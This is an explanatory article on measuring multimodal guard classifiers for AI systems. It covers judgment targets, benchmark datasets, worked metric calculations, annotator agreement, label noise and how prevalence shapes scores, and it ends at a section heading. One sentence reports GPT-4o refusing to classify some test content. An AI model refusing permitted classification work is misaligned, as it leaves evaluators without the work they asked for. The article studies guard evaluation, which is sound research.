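# Measuring the accuracy and generalization of multimodal guard classifiers

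## What a multimodal guard judges and how its verdicts are counted

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels content entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. That system is usually an assistant built on a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. A multimodal guard takes in more than text. Most accept images, and some recent ones accept audio and video. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives a common reason for keeping the guard separate from the assistant. Training the assistant to be safer can reduce its creativity and helpfulness, while adding a guard leaves the assistant unchanged.

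An input guard checks the user's message before the assistant answers. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it or while the assistant is still producing it. ResponseGuard, a small guard introduced in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), screens an answer sentence by sentence and can stop it partway. Guards are also used outside conversations. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) applied its guard to large image datasets and to the output of image generators.

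Along with the content, the input normally includes a policy (the written rules for what counts as unsafe), divided into a taxonomy, or list of harm categories. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts of the input to Meta's guard of the same name: numbered category guidelines, an instruction to classify either the user's or the assistant's messages, the conversation with its image, and the required output format. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. The instruction about whose messages to classify matters because a single conversation can have several correct labels.

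### One conversation, three judgment targets

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates three judgment targets: the image alone, the user's request together with the image, and the assistant's response with the image and request as context. For example, a user might attach a photo of a bicycle locked to a rack and ask how to cut through the lock without anyone noticing. The assistant might decline, or it might list the tools and steps.

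| Judgment target | What the guard receives | Correct label if the assistant refuses | Correct label if it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | Photo | Safe | Safe |
| Request | Photo and question | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Response | Photo, question and answer | Safe | Unsafe |

The photo is harmless. If the assistant refuses, a verdict of "safe" is correct for the image and the response but wrong for the request. An evaluator who scores an image-only guard against the request label on this example will record a miss, even though the guard worked as designed.

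Cases like this are common in test data. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a dataset of images with instructions, in which every harmless image has both a safe and an unsafe instruction written by GPT-4V.

Some requests have no clear label. Chi and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, and the response usually makes that clear, so they recommend classifying the response in such cases. On Meta's internal test set, their guard caught 62% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the unsafe responses.

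A response can also violate the policy when the photo and question both look harmless. Llama Guard 3 Vision is trained to classify any attempt to identify a real person from a picture as a privacy violation, even if the assistant gets the name wrong.

### The guards

Five guards from 2024 and 2025 cover the main designs. Their sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

- **LlavaGuard** (2024; 0.5B and 7B) takes one image and a written policy. It returns a structured record with a safety rating, a category and a short rationale. Its developers trained it to change the rating when the policy changes, for example when an operator declares a category permitted.
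- **Llama Guard 3 Vision** (November 2024; 11B) takes text with one image and classifies either the request or the response. Its 13 categories follow the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks.
- **Llama Guard 4** (2025; 12B) is Meta's successor. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), it combines the abilities of Meta's earlier text and vision guards, accepts text in several languages as well as mixed text and images, and keeps the MLCommons taxonomy. Its verdict is again safe or unsafe.
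- **ShieldGemma 2** (2025; 4B) is Google's image guard. As *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes it, the guard takes one image and one policy at a time and answers "Yes" (a violation) or "No". The relative likelihood of those two words gives a probability. Its developers tuned it for sexual, dangerous and violent content, and they put conversations outside its scope.
- **GuardReasoner-VL** (May 2025; 3B and 7B) takes text, an image or both. It writes out its reasoning, a little over 200 tokens on average, and then labels the request and the response separately as harmful or unharmful.

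All five are now reference points for newer guards. *SingGuard* (2026) compares a family of 2B to 8B guards with Llama Guard 3 Vision. *PGuard* (2026) uses Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard-7B as outside baselines. ResponseGuard, a 2B guard, gives its verdict in a single pass without writing out its reasoning. It outperformed a 3B reasoning guard on responses and was about 150 times faster, but the reasoning guard did better overall on requests.

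Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing their own SafeAtlas Guard (2B, 4B and 8B) beside four of the five older guards. On an average over seven multimodal tasks, where 100 is perfect, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 28.7, Llama Guard 4 45.1, LlavaGuard 56.4, GuardReasoner-VL-3B 75.6 and the 8B SafeAtlas Guard 79.7. The top place deserves some caution because the winning guard's developers ran the comparison, but GuardReasoner-VL is clearly still competitive, unlike Meta's two guards. Wang and colleagues also used verdicts from GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 to label part of their training data, so these older guards had some influence on the newer one.

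*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests guards on audio and video as well as text and images, and reports request and response scores separately.

### The test sets

Only some of the test sets commonly used for guards were designed to test them. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests image classifiers, and Helff and colleagues made a test set to go with LlavaGuard. VLGuard and *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are meant for training and testing assistants. BeaverTails-V, from *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is meant for both guards and assistants. Liu and colleagues assembled HarmImageTest from older image datasets for GuardReasoner-VL.

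| Test set | Judgment target | Source of images | Source of labels | Safe examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | Image | Web images from LAION-5B; AI images from Lexica | Three of the researchers | Yes: 6,098 safe, 4,048 unsafe |
| LlavaGuard test set | Image, under a stated policy | A psychology image database; Google and Bing searches | Human annotators | Yes: 824 items, balanced by rating |
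| VLGuard | Request | Five existing datasets, including memes and bad adverts | GPT-4V, through the instructions it wrote | Yes: 558 safe requests, 1,000 unsafe |
| SPA-VL | Request; response | LAION-5B | Automated judges, as preferences between answers | Not labelled as such in the original release |
| BeaverTails-V | Request; response | Yandex image search | Graded severity labels, apparently from GPT-4o | Responses yes, requests no |
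| HarmImageTest | Image | UnsafeBench and four other datasets | Taken over from those datasets | Yes |

SPA-VL needs the most care. Each item pairs a question and an image with two answers, and automated judges chose the one they preferred. The preferred answer can still be unsafe. An automated safety judge rated 11.7% of the preferred answers in the training set unsafe, against 42.2% of the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues describe the requests as harmful by construction, yet the same safety judge rated only about half of the training questions unsafe. Guard evaluations therefore tend to use SPA-VL-Eval, a set of 3,282 items that Liu and colleagues scored with ordinary harmful and unharmful labels.

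The test sets also overlap. HarmImageTest contains images from UnsafeBench, and its hateful memes come from VLGuard's processed copies. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-VL on 80% of the pool and held back the other 20% as the test set. Good results on HarmImageTest are therefore not independent of good results on the other two.

### From verdicts to metrics

Each verdict falls into one of four categories, with unsafe as the positive class. A true positive is an unsafe item that the guard flags, and a false negative is an unsafe item that it lets through. A false positive is a safe item that the guard flags, and a true negative is a safe item that it lets through.

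Suppose a guard gives each of 200 items a score between 0 and 1, and 80 of them are unsafe. In each row, the last two columns show the results if the evaluator flags every item in that row and the rows above it.

| Guard's score | Unsafe items | Safe items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 40 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.889 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 12 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.643 |
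| 0 to 0.25 | 8 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.400 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the guard flags the top two rows. That gives 60 true positives, 15 false positives, 20 false negatives and 105 true negatives, from which the standard metrics follow:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are unsafe: 60 / (60 + 15) = 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.
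- **False-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of safe items that the guard flags: 15 / (15 + 105) = 0.125.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: (60 + 105) / 200 = 0.825.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / (0.80 + 0.75) = 0.774.

The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) requires the scores themselves because it covers every threshold. One standard way to compute it is to start at the strictest threshold, multiply the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, and add the results: 0.50 × 0.889 + 0.25 × 0.800 + 0.15 × 0.643 + 0.10 × 0.400 = 0.78. A guard that scored items at random would get about 0.40 here, the share of unsafe items. ShieldGemma 2 averages 89.1% on this measure in Google's internal test. The figure shows how well the guard ranks images, but an operator still has to choose a threshold.

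Most guard papers report F1 first. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula omits true negatives, so F1 does not measure how many safe items the guard correctly leaves alone.

Llama Guard 3 Vision has nearly the same F1 in two published tests but very different error rates. Chi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.733 on requests in Meta's internal test, where the guard caught 62% of the unsafe items and flagged 5% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues report 0.74 on BeaverTails-V, where it caught 84% of the unsafe items and flagged 71% of the safe ones. An operator could tolerate a 5% false alarm rate but would probably turn the guard off at 71%.

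Small differences in F1 can also hide large differences in false-positive rate (FPR). Ji and colleagues trained two versions of their guard. One had an F1 of 0.84 and an FPR of 47%, and the other had an F1 of 0.88 and an FPR of 20%. (They describe the 47% as low, which is hard to accept for a filter that ordinary users will encounter.) Some newer benchmarks report false positives separately. *Omni-UBench* (2026) gives an FPR on benign inputs, and *Multi2AV-Safety* counts false positives on 550 benign controls. On a test set with only unsafe examples, no false positive can occur, so precision is 1 if the guard flags anything, and the FPR is undefined.

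Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a verdict. The simplest choice is the guard's native decision rule, meaning the safe or unsafe verdict in its own output format. That rule does not settle every case:

- GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify the content in Meta's test. Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which can only raise GPT-4o's recall and its false-positive rate.
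- Qwen3Guard, a text-only guard, has a middle label, "controversial". On the OpenAI Moderation test set, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 80.8% when they counted that label as safe and 68.2% when they counted it as unsafe. On another test set, SafeRLHF, the stricter reading did better.
- Text-only guards cannot read images. Liu and colleagues gave them a zero on image tests and included it in the average, which took one such guard, WildGuard, from 78.0% on text to 40.2% overall. Wang and colleagues left those cells blank.

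The choice of judgment target can change a score more than any of these. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 52.5% on requests from SPA-VL but 0.0% on both image-only test sets, where it caught practically none of the unsafe pictures. Meta's category definitions probably explain much of this, since all 13 describe kinds of responses, and a picture alone contains no response. LlavaGuard shows the opposite pattern, with 75.6% on its own image test set and 36.7% on VLGuard requests, although part of that gap must come from testing it on its own dataset.

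Responses are not always easier to classify than requests, or the reverse. In Meta's internal test, Llama Guard 3 Vision did much better on responses than on requests, with F1 scores of 0.938 and 0.733. Two tests outside Meta found the opposite. Liu and colleagues measured 0.549 on SPA-VL-Eval requests and 0.414 on the responses. *SingGuard* reports 0.55 on requests and 0.23 on responses for MMDS, a set of dialogues with separate labels for each side. The guard's F1 score therefore depends on both the target and the test set.

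## Human labels and how far people agree on them

Precision, recall and F1 all treat the test set's labels as correct. The labels come from people, or from models used in their place, and careful people often label the same image differently. When a guard disagrees with a label, its score drops by the same amount whether the guard is wrong, the label is wrong, or the policy doesn't determine the right label.

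### Kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label alike, can be misleading. If almost everything in a dataset is safe, two raters who label at random will still agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random, at their own usual rates.

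Suppose raters A and B label 100 images:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 30 | 10 |
| **A: safe** | 10 | 50 |

Two annotators agree on 80 of 100 images, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.80. Each calls 40% of the images unsafe. By chance they would both answer "unsafe" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of images and both answer "safe" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

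Now suppose they both call 5 images unsafe and 75 safe, and still disagree on 20. Raw agreement is 80% again, but p_e rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.22. Kappas from datasets with different shares of unsafe items are therefore hard to compare.

Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for several raters, with p_o calculated from pairs of raters. If three raters vote unsafe, unsafe and safe, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item counts as 1/3, and p_o is the average over all items. p_e is the sum of the squares of the labels' overall shares. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", although these cut-offs are arbitrary.

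### How UnsafeBench got its labels

Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B and Lexica with 158 keywords based on the 11 unsafe categories in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. Removing duplicates left 12,932 images. Three of the researchers did all the labelling so that nobody else had to look at the material. After all three had read the category definitions, two of them independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or not applicable. Where they disagreed, the third voted and the majority decided. In a second round, they gave each unsafe image its main harm category.

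Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, with little difference between web images (0.49) and AI-generated ones (0.46). If the calculation covered all three labels, and the annotators used them about as often as they appear in the final data, a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the images.

The researchers then excluded the 2,786 images marked as not applicable, most of which were too blurry or garbled to judge. This removed 29% of the Lexica images but only 13% of the web images, so the benchmark is cleaner than the raw output of an image generator. A guard in real use would still have to classify the garbled images.

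The benchmark keeps images that some annotators labeled safe and others unsafe. A label decided by two votes to one counts as much toward a guard's score as a unanimous one.

### Relabelling under another policy

Even a unanimous label holds only under the policy that the annotators applied. *ShieldGemma 2* explains that datasets cover different harms and often define the same harm differently, which makes direct comparison difficult. Google's team therefore relabeled UnsafeBench so that it could test its guard on the dataset.

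It started from the UnsafeBench test split of about 2,000 images and kept only those closest to its own three policies. It then relabelled the sexual images under Google's policy on sexually explicit content, the violent images under its policy on violence and gore, and the self-harm images under its policy on dangerous content. The resulting set had 603 images and far fewer positives.

The wording of the policies explains how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Google's violence policy covers "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", which leaves out milder scenes. Its dangerous content policy covers images that facilitate or encourage harmful activities, such as instructions for suicide. A picture that shows self-harm without encouraging it could be unsafe in UnsafeBench and safe under Google's rules. So few positives remained for violence and danger that the team did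 not use F1 for either category and instead reported the share of safe images that guards did not flag.

Testing a guard against the rules it was built to apply is reasonable. But the 603 images, though still called UnsafeBench, are a new test set with new labels made by the guard's own developer.

### Borderline and disputed images

A dataset's builders can rate borderline images on a scale, force them into one of two labels or throw them out. For LlavaGuard, Helff and colleagues had annotators use four ratings: highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe and generally safe. This scale lets an evaluator see whether a guard fails on extreme images, where a mistake usually does more damage, or only on borderline ones.

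The ordinary safe or unsafe score merges the four ratings into two, so a guard gets the same false positive for flagging a "barely safe" picture as for flagging a "generally safe" one.

To teach LlavaGuard to follow policy changes, Helff and colleagues also relabelled some unsafe images as safe under a policy that permits the violated category. In other samples, they permitted up to three categories unrelated to the violation, so the label stayed unsafe. About 41% of the dataset's 5,466 samples use one of these altered policies, and their labels can be interpreted only alongside the policy text.

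Throwing out disputed images makes a test easier. Suppose annotators disagree on 10% of the images in a test set, the evaluator drops those images, and a filter classifies 90% of the rest correctly. If the evaluator had kept the disputed images and labeled each one by a coin toss, the filter would score about 86%.

The cut could also hide a difference between two filters that disagree only on borderline images, which matters when a test decides which filter to use. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared image safety filters on a hand-labelled set, chose Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and used it to score 40,020 generated images.

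Dropping disputed images removes a larger share of the possibly unsafe images when unsafe images are rare. In the second kappa example above, 25 of the 100 images were called unsafe by at least one rater. Only 5 of those 25 remain if the evaluator drops every disagreement.

### What annotators disagree about

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail where annotators disagree. Its four labels are actions. For a user's request, "allow" means ordinary help, "warn" means help with a warning or restriction, "review" means that someone must first clarify or verify a fact, and "refuse" means that the rules prohibit the help. For a drafted answer, the same labels show whether it can be sent unchanged.

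Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each item independently, with the full set of rules in front of them. They agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. The other 4,032 items split as follows:

| The two labels | Items | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Allow and warn | 1,468 | 36.4% |
| Warn and refuse | 986 | 24.5% |
| Allow and review | 697 | 17.3% |
| Warn and review | 518 | 12.8% |
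| Review and refuse | 281 | 7.0% |
| Allow and refuse | 82 | 2.0% |

Only 82 items have one person choosing "allow" and the other "refuse". Most disagreements involve "warn", a middle option that ordinary guards do not have. To score such guards, He and colleagues group "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse". The counts in the table then give 91.8% agreement and a kappa of about 0.78. Raw agreement rises by six percentage points because two labels are easier to match by chance than four, while kappa, which corrects for chance, hardly changes.

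Among items that both annotators labelled either warn or review, agreement was 91% and kappa 0.817. These figures overstate how reliably people recognise the two middle actions, because they exclude the 3,432 items where one annotator chose warn or review and the other chose allow or refuse.

He and colleagues resolved disputed labels instead of dropping the items. They also had a language model judge every item, and sent another 932 to adjudication because the model's label differed from the one both humans had chosen. In adjudication, a lead annotator and a second model each proposed a label, and three annotators who had not labelled the item voted on the proposals without knowing their source. This is much more thorough than a single tie-breaking vote, although models influenced the result.

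### Checking SafeAtlas-VL against people

Wang and colleagues used models to label the 1.5 million items in their SafeAtlas-VL dataset, and then compared the labels with human judgments. The labels have five levels, from "safe core" through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core". Reported agreement ranges from 52.5% to 94.3% because the studies asked people different questions.

The highest figure comes from an audit of 4,500 images, requests and responses, in which reviewers judged 94.3% correct. They checked whether each item fitted its harm category and whether the request and response were related to the image. The audit was useful quality control, but it did not test the five safety levels.

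A second study did test the order of the levels. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of items and picked the riskier one or declared a tie. They picked the item with the higher label 80.2% of the time when the labels were at least two levels apart, and 61.8% of the time when the levels were neighbouring.

In the hardest test, five annotators assigned a level directly to each of 600 items, and the most common answer served as the reference. The original labels matched it exactly on 52.5% of items and came within one level on 83.8%, so about one in six was at least two levels off. Even a one-level error can matter, because Wang and colleagues count the top three levels as unsafe when they need a two-way label. Moving an item from the second level to the third therefore changes its label from safe to unsafe.

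Their 8B guard, which was trained on these labels, agreed with the human answers more closely than the labels did, matching them exactly in 59.8% of cases and to within one level in 91.7%. Training on many noisy examples probably averaged out some of the random errors in the labels. If so, a guard scored against the original labels can be marked wrong for verdicts that people would call correct.

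### Communities that draw the line elsewhere

Annotators can also agree with one another and still judge harm differently from other people. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) studied pictures of people who are blind or have low vision, and of people with dwarfism. For each community, they ran 400 prompts through three image generators. Community members had written the prompts about how they wish to be shown in everyday life. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 rated all 2,400 pictures safe.

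Disability experts then judged the pictures under guidelines written for each community. They found violations in 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of the pictures of people with dwarfism. Typical problems were blind people shown wearing blindfolds in everyday life and adults with dwarfism drawn as children or fantasy characters. These problems don't resemble the gore or nudity that general policies describe.

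The experts' agreement shows that this was more than noise. On a sample of 100 images, kappa was 0.97 under the dwarfism guidelines and 0.65 under the blindness guidelines. Xu and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to have a single expert label each remaining image. That seems safe for the dwarfism labels but riskier for the blindness labels, some of which a second expert would have changed.

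The experts were researchers with long-standing ties to the communities, and two advocacy organisations helped refine the guidelines. The labels are therefore an informed stand-in for community opinion. They are still enough to show that pictures in a general test set can be labelled "safe" under rules that some of the people in them would reject.

### Models as labellers

Few teams can pay people to label a million items, so models now do much of the labeling. The ShieldGemma 2 team had Google's Gemini 2 Flash label its training images, using the written policies and a few worked examples. This made it cheap to add or change a policy, but the guard also learned to apply the policies as Gemini did, including any mistakes in interpreting them.

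Wang and colleagues labelled pictures and conversations differently. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, labelled each picture, and the team discarded pictures on which the models disagreed. This removes the hard cases, just as discarding pictures that human annotators disagree on would.

For requests and responses, the team kept the disagreement among three guards (Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4), which judged every item and often differed. Because Qwen3Guard has a middle label, the three verdicts can combine in 12 ways. The team assigned each combination to one of the five levels based on how often items with that combination were unsafe in existing labelled data from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL.

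| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The rates rise steadily, as they should. But responses at the middle level, which two-way scoring counts as unsafe, were labeled unsafe slightly less than half the time. GPT-4o apparently produced the BeaverTails-V labels, so part of this check compares models with another model.

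Models can also revise labels that people made. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a commercial guard whose developers gathered public datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to review the labels. Gemini proposed changing 20.33% of 17,004 image labels and 20.90% of 48,218 text labels. In the text data, 97% of its changes were from unsafe to safe, which Avinash and colleagues attribute to earlier labelling by keyword. They were more cautious with images, accepting only changes from safe to unsafe and rejecting the 2,104 that Gemini proposed in the other direction. The final image labels were therefore stricter than both the original labels and Gemini's.

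The developers checked samples of the proposed changes by hand, but a 20% disagreement rate does not mean that 20% of the original labels were wrong, because Gemini may have made mistakes or applied a different standard. The counts also cover both training and test items. If a guard is trained and tested on labels from the same model, a high score partly measures how well the guard imitates that model.

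### The ceiling that label errors impose

Label errors limit the score even a perfect guard can get. For example, if a test set has 300 truly unsafe items and 700 truly safe ones, and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, then 30 unsafe items are labeled safe and 70 safe items are labeled unsafe.

A perfect guard flags exactly the 300 unsafe items. Scored against the faulty labels, it gets:

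- 270 true positives and 30 false positives, so precision is 270 / 300 = 0.90
- 70 false negatives, from the safe items that carry an unsafe label, so recall is 270 / 340 = 0.79
- 630 true negatives, so accuracy is (270 + 630) / 1,000 = 0.90
- an F1 of 540 / (540 + 30 + 70) = 0.84

If only 50 of the 1,000 items are truly unsafe, the same error rate still gives an accuracy of 0.90, but F1 falls to 0.47 because most of the items labelled unsafe are in fact safe.

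Real error rates are harder to determine. If every item in He and colleagues' data has one right answer and annotators make errors independently, the 8.2% disagreement on the two-way grouping would mean that each annotator is wrong about 4% of the time, before adjudication. Model-made labels can be much worse. SafeAtlas-Bench, the test set that Wang and colleagues built with the same labelling method, has 400 responses at each level. If the rates in the table above applied to it, about 23% of its two-way response labels would conflict with the kind of labels used in BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL.

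A guard can still score above the ceiling if it has learned the labellers' consistent mistakes, such as flagging every picture that contains a knife. It cannot learn their random errors. An excellent score on a noisy test set may therefore show that the guard makes the same consistent mistakes as its labellers.

Developers sometimes attribute their guard's errors to wrong labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its developers reviewed the harmful prompts their text-only guard seemed to miss and concluded that most were labelling errors in the benchmarks. That is plausible given the disagreement rates above, but a review of only the apparent failures can only raise the score. Some of the guard's apparent successes will also rest on wrong labels, so a fair audit would sample those too.

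### One written policy or a record of disagreement

There is a good case for labelling a test set under a single written policy. An operator has to either block an item or let it through, so each test item needs a definite label, and a written rule lets other people check that label. Specific rules also seem to help people agree, since annotators using the dwarfism guidelines reached a kappa of 0.97. Qu and colleagues' annotators also had written definitions but reached only 0.47, probably in part because the definitions were broad and the material was mixed.

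Including each annotator's vote in a dataset preserves disagreement that a single label loses. An evaluator can then score unanimous and split items separately and see whether a guard fails on easy cases or hard ones.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that graded labels help in training too. Their guards averaged an F1 of about 68% over 11 tests when trained on two labels and about 78% when trained on five. But the two-label version was trained only on items on which all three judges agreed, so some of the gain may come from adding the disputed examples. The judges were also models, one of which cannot process images, and their disagreement is a poor substitute for a record of human opinion.

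Votes alone don't show why annotators disagree, since a two-to-one split could come from a vague rule, a tired annotator or a real difference in values. It is probably best to fix the policy first, collect several independent votes under it, and publish those votes with the final label. Where communities want different rules, evaluators should write a policy for each and label the same images under each policy, because a pooled vote would let the larger group decide. The extra labeling costs more, and Xu and colleagues could not justify more than one expert for most of their images, even with only 2,400 to label.

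## How the metric and the mix of test examples shape a score

Even with perfect labels, a guard's score depends on how many of the test items are unsafe. Recall describes the guard's behaviour on unsafe items, and the false-positive rate (FPR) describes its behaviour on safe ones. Precision mixes the two in proportion to prevalence, the share of unsafe items:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

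A guard can therefore behave identically on two test sets and get very different precision, and F1 moves with it.

### From a test set to real traffic

Chi and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 Vision with two general-purpose OpenAI models prompted to act as guards, using Meta's internal test. They published enough figures to work out how the metric and the mix of test examples affect the scores.

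| Model | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Request | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| GPT-4o | Request | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o mini | Request | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Response | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | Response | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o mini | Response | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

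The formula also works backwards, so any row reveals the prevalence of the test:

prevalence / (1 − prevalence) = precision / (1 − precision) × FPR / recall

For Llama Guard 3 Vision, the ratio of unsafe to safe requests is 0.891 / 0.109 × 0.052 / 0.623 = 0.68, so about 41% of the requests were unsafe. The other two request rows also give 41%, as they should if all three models were tested on the same items. The response rows all give about 30%.

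Ordinary traffic to an assistant probably contains far fewer unsafe requests. The next table shows results for 10,000 requests when the guard's recall and FPR stay fixed and only the prevalence of unsafe requests changes.

| Prevalence | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.6% | 2,529 | 1,531 | 309 | 0.891 | 0.733 | 0.816 |
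| 10% | 623 | 377 | 468 | 0.571 | 0.596 | 0.916 |
| 1% | 62 | 38 | 515 | 0.108 | 0.184 | 0.945 |

At 1% prevalence, precision on requests is about 11%, so a moderator reviewing the flagged requests would find about eight harmless ones for every unsafe one. Accuracy still rises, because nearly all requests are now safe and the guard classifies most safe requests correctly. A guard that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%. Precision is higher for responses because the FPR is lower. The guard would flag about 92 unsafe responses and 158 safe ones, for a precision of 37%.

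The 11% is illustrative because it assumes that recall and FPR stay the same on real traffic, and they may not. Test builders often choose safe examples that resemble unsafe ones, while much real traffic is easy to recognise as harmless. If the FPR on real requests were 0.5% instead of 5.2%, precision at 1% prevalence would be 56%. For at least half of this guard's flags to be correct at that prevalence, the FPR would have to be about 0.6% or lower.

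Recall also depends on which unsafe items the test contains. The guard missed 38% of unsafe requests on the full test. As a baseline for another experiment, Chi and colleagues also ran it on 100 harmful conversations with images, where it missed 21% when classifying requests. On a separate set of 100 harmful conversations without images, it missed only 4%.

### The mix can change the winner

Written in terms of recall and FPR, the F1 formula becomes

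F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence)

False positives lower F1 less as the share of unsafe requests rises. Llama Guard 3 Vision has the highest F1 for requests on Meta's test, but with the same error rates it would score below both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on any set with more than about 54% unsafe requests. At the 64% share in VLGuard's test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision would have an F1 of 0.75, GPT-4o 0.80 and GPT-4o mini 0.81. But GPT-4o mini flags 68% of safe requests, so few operators would want to use it.

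A low share of unsafe examples can also make a type of content look harder to classify than it is. GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.42 on UnsafeBench's hate images. The error rates that Qu and colleagues report imply that about 16% of those images were unsafe, and that the F1 would have been 0.75 with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images.

### Test sets with only unsafe items

The extreme case is a test set with no safe items. Accuracy then equals recall and, because precision is fixed at 1, F1 depends on recall r alone:

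F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

If a test set contains only harmful examples, a guard that catches half of them gets an F1 of 0.67, and one that catches 80% gets 0.89. A guard that flags everything gets 100% on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

Published scores sometimes show that a test set contains only unsafe prompts. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the text benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, has 100 prompts. Several guards scored 99.50, 98.99 or 97.96 on it, which are exactly the F1 scores for catching 99, 98 or 96 of 100 unsafe prompts when the set has no safe ones. These scores therefore contain no information about false positives.

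A guard that flags everything also gets a high F1 on many mixed test sets. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence (the share of examples that are unsafe), so its F1 is 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence). For VLGuard's mix, that is 0.78. A guard with no false positives would have to catch 64% of the unsafe requests to match that score.

A classifier that flags nearly every image can still get a high F1 if most of the test images are unsafe. *ShieldGemma 2* contains an example from Google's internal test for dangerous content, where 67% of the images are unsafe. LlavaGuard, running under its own original policy, had a precision of 67.0%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80.3%. Since its precision equals the share of unsafe images, it must have flagged practically every image. ShieldGemma 2's F1 on the same images was only 13 points higher, at 93.7%, even though it is a usable filter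 with a false positive rate of about 9%, calculated from its scores and the share of unsafe images.

Wang and colleagues include requests from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL in their comparison and describe the requests in both datasets as unsafe-only, but their own data contradict this for at least one of the two. When they calibrated their five levels on pooled requests from both datasets, only 2.7% of the requests at the safest level had an unsafe label in the original data. If both datasets were unsafe-only, that figure would be 100%.

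The safe requests probably come from SPA-VL. Wang and colleagues normally chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data, and for SPA-VL requests they used 35 on their guard's 100-point risk scale. If those requests were all unsafe, raising the threshold could only lose correct flags, so they would have had no reason to set it that high. For BeaverTails-V requests they used 20, the lowest threshold in the comparison, which is consistent with that set either including safe requests or having none.

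*GuardAlign (2026)*, a paper on making multimodal assistants safer, describes SPA-VL's original test set as balanced, with 265 harmful examples out of 530. SPA-VL-Eval, which Wang and colleagues used, is a different and larger selection, so its share of harmful examples may differ.

The SPA-VL scores can therefore reasonably be read as ordinary F1, and the BeaverTails-V request scores as recall in another form. LLaVAShield-7B, another guard in the comparison, came first on BeaverTails-V requests with 98.9%, which would mean a recall of about 98%, but scored only 62.7% on SPA-VL requests. Without the BeaverTails-V requests, its average over the multimodal tasks drops from 68.6% to 63.6%. The 8B SafeAtlas Guard drops only from 79.7% to 78.5% and stays in first place.

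### Two ways to average

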